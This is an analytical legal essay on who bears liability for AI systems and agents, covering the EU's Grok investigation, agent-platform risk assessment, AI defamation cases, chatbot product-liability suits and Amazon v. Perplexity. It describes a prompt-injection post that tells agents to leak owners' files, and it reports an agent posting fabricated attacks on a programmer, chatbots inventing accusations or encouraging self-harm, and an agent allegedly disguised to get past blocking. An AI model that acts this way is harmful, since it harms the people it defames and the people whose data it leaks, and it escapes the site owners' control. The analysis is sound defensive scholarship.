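The European Commission opened a formal investigation into X on 26 January 2026. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether X sent it a special report before releasing functions with a critical impact. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that the risks "seem to have materialised". The Commission also extended an older investigation to cover X's switch to a recommender system based on Grok, according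 to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026).

Whether X produced the special report may be the easiest point to prove, because the report either exists or does not. X could still argue that no one could have recognised the impact as critical in advance. That defence looks weak for a tool that edits photographs of real people on request, because apps for making fake nudes were already notorious.

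More than ten months later, the investigation has produced no decision. The Commission's list, updated in July, showed no preliminary findings on Grok. At that stage, the Commission tells a company what it believes the company did wrong. The Temu case took nine months to reach that stage. In December, Vergnolle still treated the outcome of the Grok investigation as open.

In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching different duties. It objected to the design of X's blue checkmarks, which could mislead users, and to defects in its advertising archive. It also found that X had not given researchers effective access to public data, as eucrim reports. This last breach is indirectly relevant to Grok, because researchers with better access might have noticed the images sooner.

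The Commission accepted X's plan to correct these breaches on 15 July 2026, but X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X. Vergnolle fears that American pressure could weaken enforcement. She argues that if the Commission can't secure consequences over child sexual abuse images, which hardly anyone disputes are illegal, it will have little chance with disinformation or addictive design.

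### Assessing a service full of agents

No designated company has yet published a risk assessment of a service where agents do most of the posting, but Articles 34 and 35 provide enough detail to work out what a good one would contain.

The risk assessment would start with coordinated posting, because one deployer can make many agents look like a crowd. The company should estimate what share of the posts and votes on a topic comes from agents with the same deployer. If 900 of the 1,000 votes for an accusation come from one person's agents, a ranking based on votes will treat the accusation as popular even though it isn't.

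Article 35 allows the company to change its design and its recommender system, so it could limit how many agents each person registers and count the votes of one person's agents as a single vote. To do so, it would need to link agents to their deployers, which would make users less anonymous. After *Coyote*, closer control of the ranking might also weaken the company's claim to the hosting exemption.

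In December 2024, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over this sort of manipulation, after Romania's constitutional court annulled an election following reports of influence operations on the platform. EFF notes that the proceedings concern, among other things, "coordinated inauthentic manipulation or automated exploitation of the service". People directed the alleged campaign. Using agents would make a similar one cheaper to run, but TikTok would have the same duty to look for it.

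On an agent platform, an agent can pose as a person, a person can pose as an agent, and an intruder can post through somebody else's agent, as Moltbook's exposed tokens allowed. The company should have testers attempt each kind of impersonation and record how often they succeed and how long the company takes to notice. It could respond by checking more carefully who controls an account and replacing stolen tokens faster.

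Labels would also help, but Article 35's labelling example covers only images, audio and video that falsely appear authentic. For a written post, the company would have to rely on the article's more general examples, such as adapting its interface to give users more information.

Agents may obey what they read, a risk that human forums hardly face. In a prompt injection, someone writes text that a language model wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, someone could write a forum post instructing every agent that reads it to publish its owner's private files. This risk falls under the Act's category of fundamental rights, which include privacy and the protection of personal data.

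The company can't see what visiting agents do on their owners' computers, so it should run its own test agents, using common frameworks and several models. It could plant harmless instructions in test posts and count how many agents follow them. If many do, Article 35 would support filtering posts that contain commands and warning other platforms about such posts. The company should also protect any instruction file of its own against intruders, for example by requiring two employees to approve each change.

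How fast such an instruction spreads depends on how many other agents each obedient agent recruits. Suppose agents visit every four hours, roughly as Moltbook's instructions provide, and each one that obeys gets two more to obey on their next visit. After 12 hours, 15 agents have obeyed, including the first. After a day, 127 have, and in just under three days the total passes 262,000, more than all the active agents that De Marzo, Marin and Garcia counted on Moltbook. If two obedient agents recruit only one more between them, the instruction reaches about two agents on average before it stops spreading.

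The company can therefore measure the recruitment rate. To reduce the harm, it can bring that rate below one by filtering commands, or slow the agents down so that moderators have time to react. If agents in the example visited every hour, more than 8,000 agents, rather than 15, would have obeyed after 12 hours. Real outbreaks would be less regular, since some agents would refuse and others would see the post twice.

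Speed matters for ordinary posts as well. The DSA's recitals cite a benchmark of 24 hours for handling notices of illegal hate speech, and an agent can repeat a post thousands of times in that period. Either limiting the number of posts per deployer or delaying the appearance of new accounts' posts in recommendations would do more against this than adding moderators. Article 35 permits both measures as changes to a platform's design or ranking.

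The recitals also encourage companies to test their assumptions with the groups most affected. For an agent platform, these include people who never visit it, such as volunteers who receive unwanted code from agents. A company that consulted only its users would hear mainly from deployers.

### Criticisms of the duties

The DSA does not define "systemic". The DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports* calls the concept "elusive", and AlgorithmWatch (2023) complained that the law lists many ways to reduce risks but gives little guidance on how to assess them. One agent's attack on a volunteer is probably not a systemic risk, but a design that lets thousands of deployers launch such attacks probably is. In cases between these, a company can choose the interpretation that requires it to do less.

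The best defence of the Act's open list is that it already covers agents, which a precise list from 2022 would have left out. The Commission can also make the duties more specific through guidelines and decisions such as the one on Temu.

The official guidance so far is not encouraging. In late 2025 the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, produced its first report on systemic risks with the Commission. According to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*, the report covered generative AI and identified "massive risks", but described the platforms' management of them as generally effective. At about the same time, X's users were making sexualised images with Grok.

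*Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the board for covering only risks that had already materialised, although the DSA also includes foreseeable ones. This gap is serious for agent platforms, because most large-scale harms from them are foreseeable but have not yet happened.

Critics also object that companies assess themselves. X's reports are the clearest evidence of this problem, since they left out the function that caused the most trouble. The problem extends beyond X. Liberties and EPD, two European civil-society groups, reviewed the second round of assessments and found no baseline measurements, so outsiders could not judge whether the companies' measures had worked. On an agent platform, a company might report that it had "strengthened its filters" against prompt injection without revealing how many test agents obeyed injected instructions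 before and after the change.

The argument for self-assessment is that each company knows its own systems best, and the Commission could not inspect 28 designated services from scratch every year. The legislators provided for audits and researchers' access because they did not intend to rely on the company's word, and Temu's fine shows that the Commission can reject an inadequate assessment. But these checks are slow. X omitted Grok from three reports in a row, and the Commission opened its investigation only after the images had spread. Requiring companies to publish a few standard measurements would make omissions easier to spot.

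Victims receive none of the money from a fine, so if the Commission fines X over Grok, a woman whose photograph a stranger altered with it will get nothing. Defenders can reply that Articles 34 and 35 aim to prevent harm to large numbers of people, most of whom would never sue. Article 54 of the DSA does let recipients of a service seek damages, under EU and national law, for losses caused by a company's breach of its obligations.

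That right may be hard to use. If the woman has never used X, she may not be a recipient. If she is, she still has to show that a proper assessment would have led X to adopt a safeguard, and that this safeguard would have stopped the image. A finding by the Commission that X should have assessed Grok before releasing it would help her show the first, but she would have to wait for it. A claim against the company whose model made the image would not depend on X's risk assessment.

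## Claims against the company whose model produced the words or images

Even where no safe harbour applies, the victim must prove that the company behind the model committed a legal wrong. For false statements, that wrong is usually defamation. When a chatbot contributes to someone's injury or death, the claim is more often for product liability, the law on defective products.

### Who read the statement, and whether they believed it

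A defamation claimant in the United States has to prove that the defendant, with some degree of fault, published a false and damaging statement of fact about the claimant. Publishing a statement means communicating it to at least one person other than the victim. A chatbot's company makes a new publication each time the model answers a prompt, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025).

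The victim rarely sees other people's chats, which makes publication harder to prove than for a forum post. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 false statements by its AI tools, including invented rape accusations and an invented criminal record. Google objected that he had not identified who received them. Judge Meghan Adams rejected this objection in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* on 24 July 2026 and let the case proceed.

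Starbuck had alleged that two people approached him about output they got from Google's AI. He also alleged that the AI had produced a statement that it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams accepted this figure because a Delaware court considers at this stage only whether a claim could possibly succeed. The figure is poor evidence, since a chatbot can make up a number of users just as it can make up a criminal record. Google's records would be much better evidence, and Starbuck can now ask for them in discovery.

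Even a statement that someone is known to have read may not count as defamatory if that reader had good reason to disbelieve it. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a fictitious summary accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*). Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial on 19 May 2025.

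Under Georgia law, a statement can be defamatory only if a reader could reasonably understand it as describing "actual facts", according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, LLC* (2025). Cason applied this test to a reader in Riehl's position. ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could make mistakes, and its information ended before the date of the lawsuit. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, according to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Cason also relied on Riehl never having believed the accusation. Delaware law doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement, so a reader's disbelief would not have defeated Starbuck's claim.

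Google wants courts to give disclaimers a much wider effect. In an Illinois case, a man complained that an AI Overview, the summary Google displays above its search results, had described him as serving a life sentence for multiple murders. According to Mealey's *Google* (2026), the company replied that its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from taking the answer as fact.

The argument would also excuse people who repeat rumours. UK Human Rights Blog, drawing on the law professor Eugene Volokh, points out that they can be liable even though listeners know that rumours may be false. Companies also advertise how well their models answer difficult questions. A general warning should matter less than a specific reason for doubt, such as Riehl's knowledge that the lawsuit was too recent for ChatGPT to have read. In *Starbuck*, Adams postponed the question of Google's disclaimers because she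 had no evidence of what they said, how prominent they were or who saw them.

### What the company knew

A private person usually has to prove at least negligence. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The US Supreme Court bases this requirement on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. When the defendant is a company, the claimant must show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind, but with a chatbot, nobody at the company reads an answer before the user does.

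Walters argued that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could invent things and marketed it as a research tool anyway. Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. She also found no negligence, which Gibson Dunn, the law firm that defended OpenAI, attributes to the company's efforts to reduce errors and warn users. Cason also held that Walters could not recover damages, which was enough by itself to end the case.

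The American Enterprise Institute (2025) welcomed the ruling as an incentive to keep warning users and improving models, and noted that a victim has a better chance against a newspaper that prints the chatbot's accusation. The invented quotations attributed to Scott Shambaugh in Ars Technica illustrate this difference. The maker of the AI tool could point to whatever warnings it had given the reporter, while Ars Technica had presented the quotations to its readers as fact. But in many cases people believe a model's output without any newspaper having published it.

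Starbuck has a stronger argument about knowledge than Walters had, because he complained to Google before its AI made the statements he is suing over. He first complained about false answers in 2023. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 statements date from 14 August or later. If the letters identified the same accusations, and the staff who could have corrected them did nothing, Google may have known that its AI was repeating falsehoods.

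Adams had not seen the letters, and she left open whether the legal department counts as responsible for what the AI publishes. Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory, so her ruling does not decide that question either.

Starbuck's other theory is that Google deliberately engineered its AI to damage him, and he says the AI admitted it. Adams called the theory "sensational" but declined to dismiss it before discovery. Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) discussed the same theory in September. The theory shouldn't carry much weight without documents or testimony from Google's staff, because a language model can produce a confession about its own design without access to the facts. Delaware's rules are unusually permissive at this stage, as Volokh discusses in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), and a federal court might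 have demanded more.

*Wolf River Electric v. Google* would test the easier standard of negligence. Wolf River, a Minnesota solar company with about 200 employees, alleges that an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it over deceptive sales practices, and that none of the pages Google cited contained this claim. One customer allegedly cancelled a $150,000 contract because of the overview. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as considerably stronger than earlier ones, because Wolf River appears to be a private claimant with evidence of financial loss.

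The parties have so far fought over which court should hear the case. Wolf River claimed losses of $24.7 million in a March 2025 letter and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. Google tried to move the case to federal court that June, but it had missed the deadline, which was 30 days after the letter. On 9 January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts.

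If the case reaches a jury, Wolf River could argue that a careful company would have made its software compare each summary with the pages it cites. UK Human Rights Blog similarly suggests that companies could make chatbots recheck their answers automatically, since chatbots often find their own mistakes when users ask for more detail. Wolf River would still need evidence that such a check was practical when the overview appeared and would have caught this error. Google could answer that it had already taken reasonable precautions, as OpenAI successfully did in *Walters*.

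### Google's own statement, according to a Munich court

The Munich Regional Court took a much stricter approach to AI Overviews in LG München I (2026). On 28 May it ordered Google not to repeat a series of false claims about a publishing house and its subsidiary. When someone typed the publisher's name into Google, it suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described dishonest practices, customers trapped in subscriptions and links to dubious companies. One of the sources it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

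The court held Google liable as a "direct disturber", someone whose own conduct causes an unlawful interference. Under German law, search engines usually have to act only after someone alerts them to an obvious violation. Google argued that this rule applied because the overview merely summarised other people's pages.

The judges disagreed and refused Google the hosting exemption. They treated the text as Google's own statement because the overview had its own wording and structure, and included advice for readers and accusations that none of the linked pages contained. Google had also introduced the AI and was the only party with influence over its algorithms.

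Its reasons for not extending the search-engine rule are persuasive. Google cannot check whether every page on the internet is true, but it can compare its summary with the pages it draws on. The internet also works without AI summaries, while hardly anyone could use it without search. Applying the search-engine rule would also leave a gap in the publisher's protection, because the publisher could not sue the linked websites for an accusation they had never made.

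Google also argued that users know they have to check AI answers against the links. The court replied that a newspaper is liable for a misleading headline even if the article corrects it, because many people read only the headline. It added that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. This reasoning is also a good answer to Google's argument in Illinois.

The ruling is only an interim order to stop, backed by fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, and it awards no damages. The judges also considered whether a company should have to check an AI statement only after a complaint, but they did not have to decide this because the publisher had complained on 2 February and a similar overview appeared eight days later. Google announced on 12 June that it planned to appeal, according to Utah Independent's *German court holds Google responsible for AI search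 errors*.

### Why the American and German courts reason differently

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood in the Munich case ordinary but the theory of liability very unusual. Much of the contrast with *Walters* comes from the remedies the claimants sought. The publisher asked for an order against repetition, while Walters sought damages. German courts grant such orders without proof of fault because they only require the defendant to stop doing something unlawful. A German claimant who wants damages normally has to prove fault too, and American courts are reluctant to forbid speech in advance, especially before a trial.

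The burden of proof also differs. In Munich, Google had to prove that its factual claims were true if they could seriously damage the publisher's reputation, and anonymous customer reviews were not enough. An American claimant generally has to prove that the statement was false, at least on matters of public concern. This can be difficult when a chatbot makes a vague accusation about events that never happened.

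The courts also gave free speech different weight. American law protects speakers by requiring fault, regardless of how they produced the statement. The Munich court balanced Google's freedom of expression against the publisher's reputation and gave that freedom less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion. The court considered the overview mainly a commercial service that did not express anyone's conviction.

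The difference is partly due to the facts. Riehl was a sceptical journalist using a chatbot that had warned him, whereas the judges in Munich had an ordinary searcher in mind and found no warning in the overview's text. An American jury could well find for a business in the publisher's position. Still, the German approach gives victims a fairly quick order against a false statement that nobody at the company intended or knew about, which American law mostly doesn't.

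### Garcia and the free-speech defence

Defamation law does not help people harmed by words that are not false. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the developer of Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. He had become obsessed with a chatbot that imitated Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Brittain reports in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* that Garcia accused Character Technologies of programming its chatbots to pose as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover.

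American product liability law can make a manufacturer strictly liable when a defect in its product, such as a flawed design or a missing warning, injures someone. But courts have generally refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not strictly liable for the book's contents. Character.AI could likewise avoid strict liability if its product is only words.

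Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims proceed on 21 May 2025. She treated the Character.AI app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app itself, such as weak age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Courts draw a similar distinction between design and content under Section 230, a defence that Character.AI did not raise in its motion.

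Character.AI relied on the First Amendment instead. Its strongest argument is that people have a right to receive speech, and the government cannot freely restrict a text just because software wrote it. The company can add that its staff make expressive choices when they train a model and set rules for its answers. The opposing argument is that the words that reached Setzer expressed nobody's message, because no human chose them or even knew what they were.

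Conway was not persuaded at this stage, writing that the companies "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM" are speech. But she did not finally rule that AI output lacks protection, and she allowed Character.AI to raise its users' right to receive speech. If a later court treats such output as speech, a company would have a better defence against claims that a chatbot said something cruel or dangerous than against claims over missing age checks. The defence would help less in defamation, where the First Amendment already applies through the fault requirement and does not protect a falsehood if the claimant can prove the required fault.

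Google also remained in the case. Character.AI's founders had worked for Google, which later rehired them and licensed the start-up's technology. Garcia called Google a co-creator of that technology, while Google said it had not created, designed or managed the app. Conway refused to rule out that Google had aided the alleged wrongdoing. Her order matters to model providers because it shows that a firm behind a chatbot may have to defend itself even if another company runs the service.

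In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. No jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's decision to treat the app as a product. Other judges can follow her reasoning but don't have to.

Her distinction between the app and its ideas matters for personas that users design. Suppose again that Alice writes a character on Character.AI and it encourages Ben to hurt himself. Ben could base his claim on what the company controls, such as age checks, model training and the app's response when a user mentions suicide. Alice's authorship would not defeat that claim, because the company invites the public to write characters and can foresee that some will be manipulative.

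Ben's claim would be weaker if he were really complaining about Alice's written description, which is her expression and is only stored by the company. He would also have to prove that a safer design would have prevented his injury. If Alice had told the character to ignore any mention of self-harm, the company could blame her. Ben could reply that the app should not have let her switch off such a basic safeguard.

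### The suits over Grok's images

Women and children whose photographs Grok altered are bringing product liability claims over a different kind of injury. In January 2026 Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with xAI's founder, Elon Musk, sued the company in New York over sexualised images of her. She alleged, among other things, that Grok's design was defective. Other claimants filed proposed class actions in California.

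xAI responded to St. Clair with a suit in Texas, relying on terms of service that require users to bring their claims there. Such a clause does nothing against a victim who never agreed to the terms. Product liability has a similar advantage for strangers, since it can protect bystanders as well as users.

The claimants' difficulty is that strict product liability developed for physical injuries and property damage, while fake nudes cause humiliation and distress. Courts may require a psychiatric injury or tell the claimants to rely on privacy law. Their case against Grok's design looks strong, because xAI could have made Grok refuse to undress real people in images, and this would not have required reading anyone's posts.

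States can avoid some of these difficulties by banning the function. Minnesota's law against AI "nudification" took effect on 1 August 2026, and xAI sued to block it. A federal court refused a temporary restraining order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). The law stays in force while the suit continues, but the refusals are not a final judgment on whether it is valid.

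### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

EU Directive 2024/2853 expressly treats software as a product, whether people download it or use it over the internet. The directive replaces the 1985 product liability rules for products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and its recitals name AI developers as manufacturers. Liability is strict, but the victim must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

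A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the product can learn or acquire new features after release. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise from updates, or from missing security updates, while the software is under its control. A company that substantially modifies an older model may have to treat the result as a new product under the new rules.

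Proving a defect in a language model could be extremely expensive, so the directive helps claimants. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product is defective. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, a causal link or both, the court must presume what the claimant has shown to be likely. The company can rebut each presumption.

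If Ben lived in an EU country, for example, he could use several saved chats to show that the character had encouraged self-harm, and he could ask for the company's safety tests. He would not have to explain which part of the model's training had gone wrong. If the tests showed that the model reliably refused such conversations, the company could use them in its defence.

The damage must belong to one of a few kinds:

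- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for professional purposes

Harm to reputation is not on this list, and the recitals say that pure economic loss and invasions of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves. Only natural persons can claim, so a company like Wolf River could not use the directive. A woman humiliated by a Grok image would need a recognised psychological injury to claim. Even then, xAI could cite a recital saying that information is not a product. She would answer that her complaint is about the software that made the image, much as Garcia's was about the app and not its ideas.

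An online platform that lets consumers buy from traders can also be liable, but only if it meets two conditions. It must present the product so that an average consumer would think the platform itself, or a trader under its control, supplied it. It must also have failed, within a month of the victim's request, to name a responsible business in the EU or the firm that supplied the product. A shop that sells ready-made agents under its own brand could meet these conditions. Moltbook would not be liable under this rule merely for hosting agents' posts, because its readers do not buy anything from the agents.

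The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, it is liable for defects in that software. The exemption protects volunteers, but it can leave a victim with nobody to sue when a person downloads a free framework and runs it at home.

British law is less clear, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as goods or electricity, and downloaded software does not fit easily into either category.

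### The model providers and OpenClaw in the MJ Rathbun incident

If Shambaugh wanted to sue a model provider for defamation in the United States, he would first have to find out which of the deployer's models generated the attack. A provider that ran the model on its own servers might still have a record of the text, but someone would have to know which provider to ask.

Publication would be easy to prove against whoever posted the attack, because it appeared on a public blog and strangers discussed it. It would be harder to prove against the provider, which sent the text only to the deployer's software. Shambaugh could argue that the provider should have expected an agent to post what the model wrote. That argument is plausible if the provider sells its models for use in agents, but *Walters* and *Starbuck* both concerned companies that showed the words directly to users.

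Disclaimers would help the provider less than they helped OpenAI, because the provider gave its warnings to the deployer and the blog's readers never saw them. Readers may have discounted the post because an AI had signed it, but some commenters took the agent's side. Shambaugh would have to base his claim on the invented details, as he would with a notice to GitHub under EU law.

Proving fault would be the biggest obstacle. Even if a court treated Shambaugh as a private person, he would have to show that a careful provider would have stopped the attack. Unlike Google in Starbuck's case, the provider had received no complaint beforehand. It could also argue that a blunt blog post about a programmer looks much like legitimate criticism, and that no filter could tell which details were false. Shambaugh's best evidence would be tests showing that the model readily invents facts about real people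 when given a combative personality file, along with proof that the provider knew this and could have trained the model differently.

The Munich ruling would help Shambaugh less than it appears to. Google displayed the overview on its own page as its own answer, and the court stressed that only Google could influence the AI. MJ Rathbun's post appeared under the agent's name, and the deployer's instructions had influenced it. A German court might therefore treat the provider as an "indirect disturber", someone who knowingly contributes to another's violation and has the legal power to prevent it. An indirect disturber normally has to act only after a complaint. Shambaugh could then ask the provider to stop its model from repeating the accusation, if the model ran on the provider's servers.

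OpenClaw's developer, Peter Steinberger, is even less directly connected to the words. His software did not produce the accusation, even if its template let the agent rewrite its personality file. A negligence claim would have to establish that a framework's author has a duty to protect strangers' reputations, which an American court would be reluctant to accept. Strict product liability would fail because the harm is to reputation, even if the court treated OpenClaw as a product.

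The new EU directive would not change this result. The attack happened ten months before the directive applies, and the directive does not cover damage to reputation. Even for a later injury, OpenClaw could fall under the open-source exemption if it was not supplied commercially. OpenAI's backing does not by itself make the supply commercial, but charging users or collecting their personal data for other business purposes could.

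However, a company that sold a version of OpenClaw next year would be liable if a defect in it made an agent wipe a customer's family photographs, even if the defect came from the free code. The directive covers the loss of private data.

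## Responsibility for what agents do: access, contracts and purchases

Section 230 and the EU's hosting exemption cover information that other people supply. An agent that deletes someone's photographs, logs in to an account or orders furniture isn't publishing anything. A person harmed by such an act usually needs to know who entered a computer or who made a contract, and these laws don't determine either.

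An order on an online marketplace is a short message that the marketplace stores and passes on, so a safe harbour may well protect the marketplace from liability for carrying it. But if a seller ships 1,000 kettles and isn't paid, her complaint is about the missing payment rather than the message, and only contract law determines who owes her the money.

Hacking law and contract law both depend on what a person intended or agreed to, which makes them difficult to apply to agents. A court has to attribute an agent's action to somebody, and that person may not have known about it.

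### How Perplexity's assistant shops on Amazon

This problem first reached an American appeals court in a dispute over shopping. In 2025, Perplexity, an AI start-up, released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer. Its optional agent, the Assistant, can browse and buy things on request.

Suppose a user asks the Assistant to buy toilet paper on Amazon. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back an instruction about what to do on the page, and the user's browser then communicates with Amazon. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) stresses that, on the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly.

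Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that its agents were not allowed in the store. A browser normally sends each website a "user-agent string", a line of text that identifies the software, and Perplexity chose not to use one that revealed the Assistant. In a cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as Google Chrome and that, within 24 hours of Amazon introducing a measure to block the agent, Perplexity had released a version that got round it. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the string.

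Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, but it also lets victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information from it, and that this caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

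On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept the Assistant out of Amazon's customer accounts until the case was over. She found that Perplexity probably had permission from the customers to enter their accounts, but not from Amazon. She followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to send messages through its users' Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop. The appeals court put Chesney's injunction on hold, and according to Ballard Spahr (2026) it never took effect.

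### The ruling of 4 August 2026

At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested an analogy in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a report carried by Stockopedia. The panel eventually chose a different analogy, in which the user walks in and brings a tool.

In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) began with the text of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. "Whoever" means a person or a company. He wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it could not itself have accessed anything.

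Smith also held that Perplexity had not used the Assistant to access Amazon's system. Following the Supreme Court, he took "access" to mean entering a computer system, and concluded that the user enters Amazon's system with the Assistant's help. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to entry by Perplexity. He distinguished *Power Ventures* because the court in that case had assumed that the company accessed Facebook and had considered only whether it had permission.

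The rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, supported the same result. Smith worried that if Perplexity's access to Amazon were a crime, customers who asked it to buy toilet paper might be guilty of aiding that crime. He doubted that Congress intended this when it passed a law against hacking.

The court therefore cancelled the injunction. It also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. For example, Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price, but customers who chose to use the Assistant would not necessarily blame Amazon for that.

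Smith wrote that the court was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The decision concerns only the meaning of "access" in two statutes, on the facts presented at an early stage of one case. It leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable if it exercised more control over the Assistant, and whether it could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. Amazon can still regulate its store through its terms of service, according to a footnote in the decision.

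The reasoning is weakest where it depends on which computer runs the software. Many agents run on the provider's computers instead of the user's. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, gives the example of ChatGPT's agent, which works on its own virtual computer. A user could give that agent the same instruction and receive the same toilet paper, but the provider's machine would contact Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* therefore warns developers that such agents carry more legal risk.

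Wu would ask whether the agent was doing what the user asked. If it was, the provider should presumptively share the user's right to enter. The provider would lose this protection if it used the session for its own purposes, such as collecting Amazon's prices for its own product. This test is better because a company can't benefit from it just by rearranging its servers. It is harder to apply because a store can't see what the user asked for, but Wu answers that the store can examine the requests it receives and obtain the rest in discovery.

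Amazon argued in its request for a rehearing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against what agents may do in their systems, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The argument has some merit, because a store can see every agent that enters and stop one that misbehaves, whereas a user may not be watching. But the store can do this only if agents identify themselves, and the August ruling gives Perplexity no reason to make the Assistant do so. Amazon also has commercial reasons for keeping out rival agents, and Wu points out that Amazon's own "Buy for Me" feature shops on other retailers' sites.

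### Terms of service after the ruling

MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request on 10 September and left the August decision in place. Eleven days later, Amazon returned to the trial court with an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers do. The accusation could matter because the August ruling relied on a particular account of what those servers do.

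Amazon also began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Users who tried to shop through Muse saw a notice that access by an unauthorised agent violates the conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse cannot see people's passwords. Constantin observes that Amazon now relies on contract law rather than hacking law in both disputes.

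Contract claims over unwanted software can succeed. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that copying public profiles from LinkedIn was not hacking, but the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended in 2022 with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray.

Amazon's notice describes an agreement with its customers. Unless Perplexity also accepted those terms, Amazon would need another claim against Perplexity, such as tortious interference, which means wrongfully causing someone to break a contract. Suing the customers would be simpler legally but bad for business. Amazon's terms let it close their accounts, but Wu found nothing in the record suggesting it had closed any for using the Assistant.

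Goldman still sees a problem for customers. In his comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, he asks where the ruling leaves users if they are the ones who access the site, since they could face serious liability for sending out an agent without first checking the rules of every site it might visit. He also recognises that site owners need some legal power to keep out hostile visitors, but expects them to claim more than they need.

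MJ Rathbun's activity on matplotlib would make a weak case under either computer-access law or contract law. GitHub permits machine accounts, so the agent did not break into anything. The maintainers had a contribution policy, but they would have to prove that the deployer had agreed to it as a contract and that the breach caused a loss.

### An agent that nobody told to enter

The Ninth Circuit could say that the user accessed Amazon because the user had asked the Assistant to go there. But an agent with a broader goal may enter a system that nobody mentioned. For example, a deployer might tell an agent to find a cheaper supplier. The agent might then find a working password in a forum message, as an agent could have done in Moltbook's exposed conversations, and use it to read a company's private price list.

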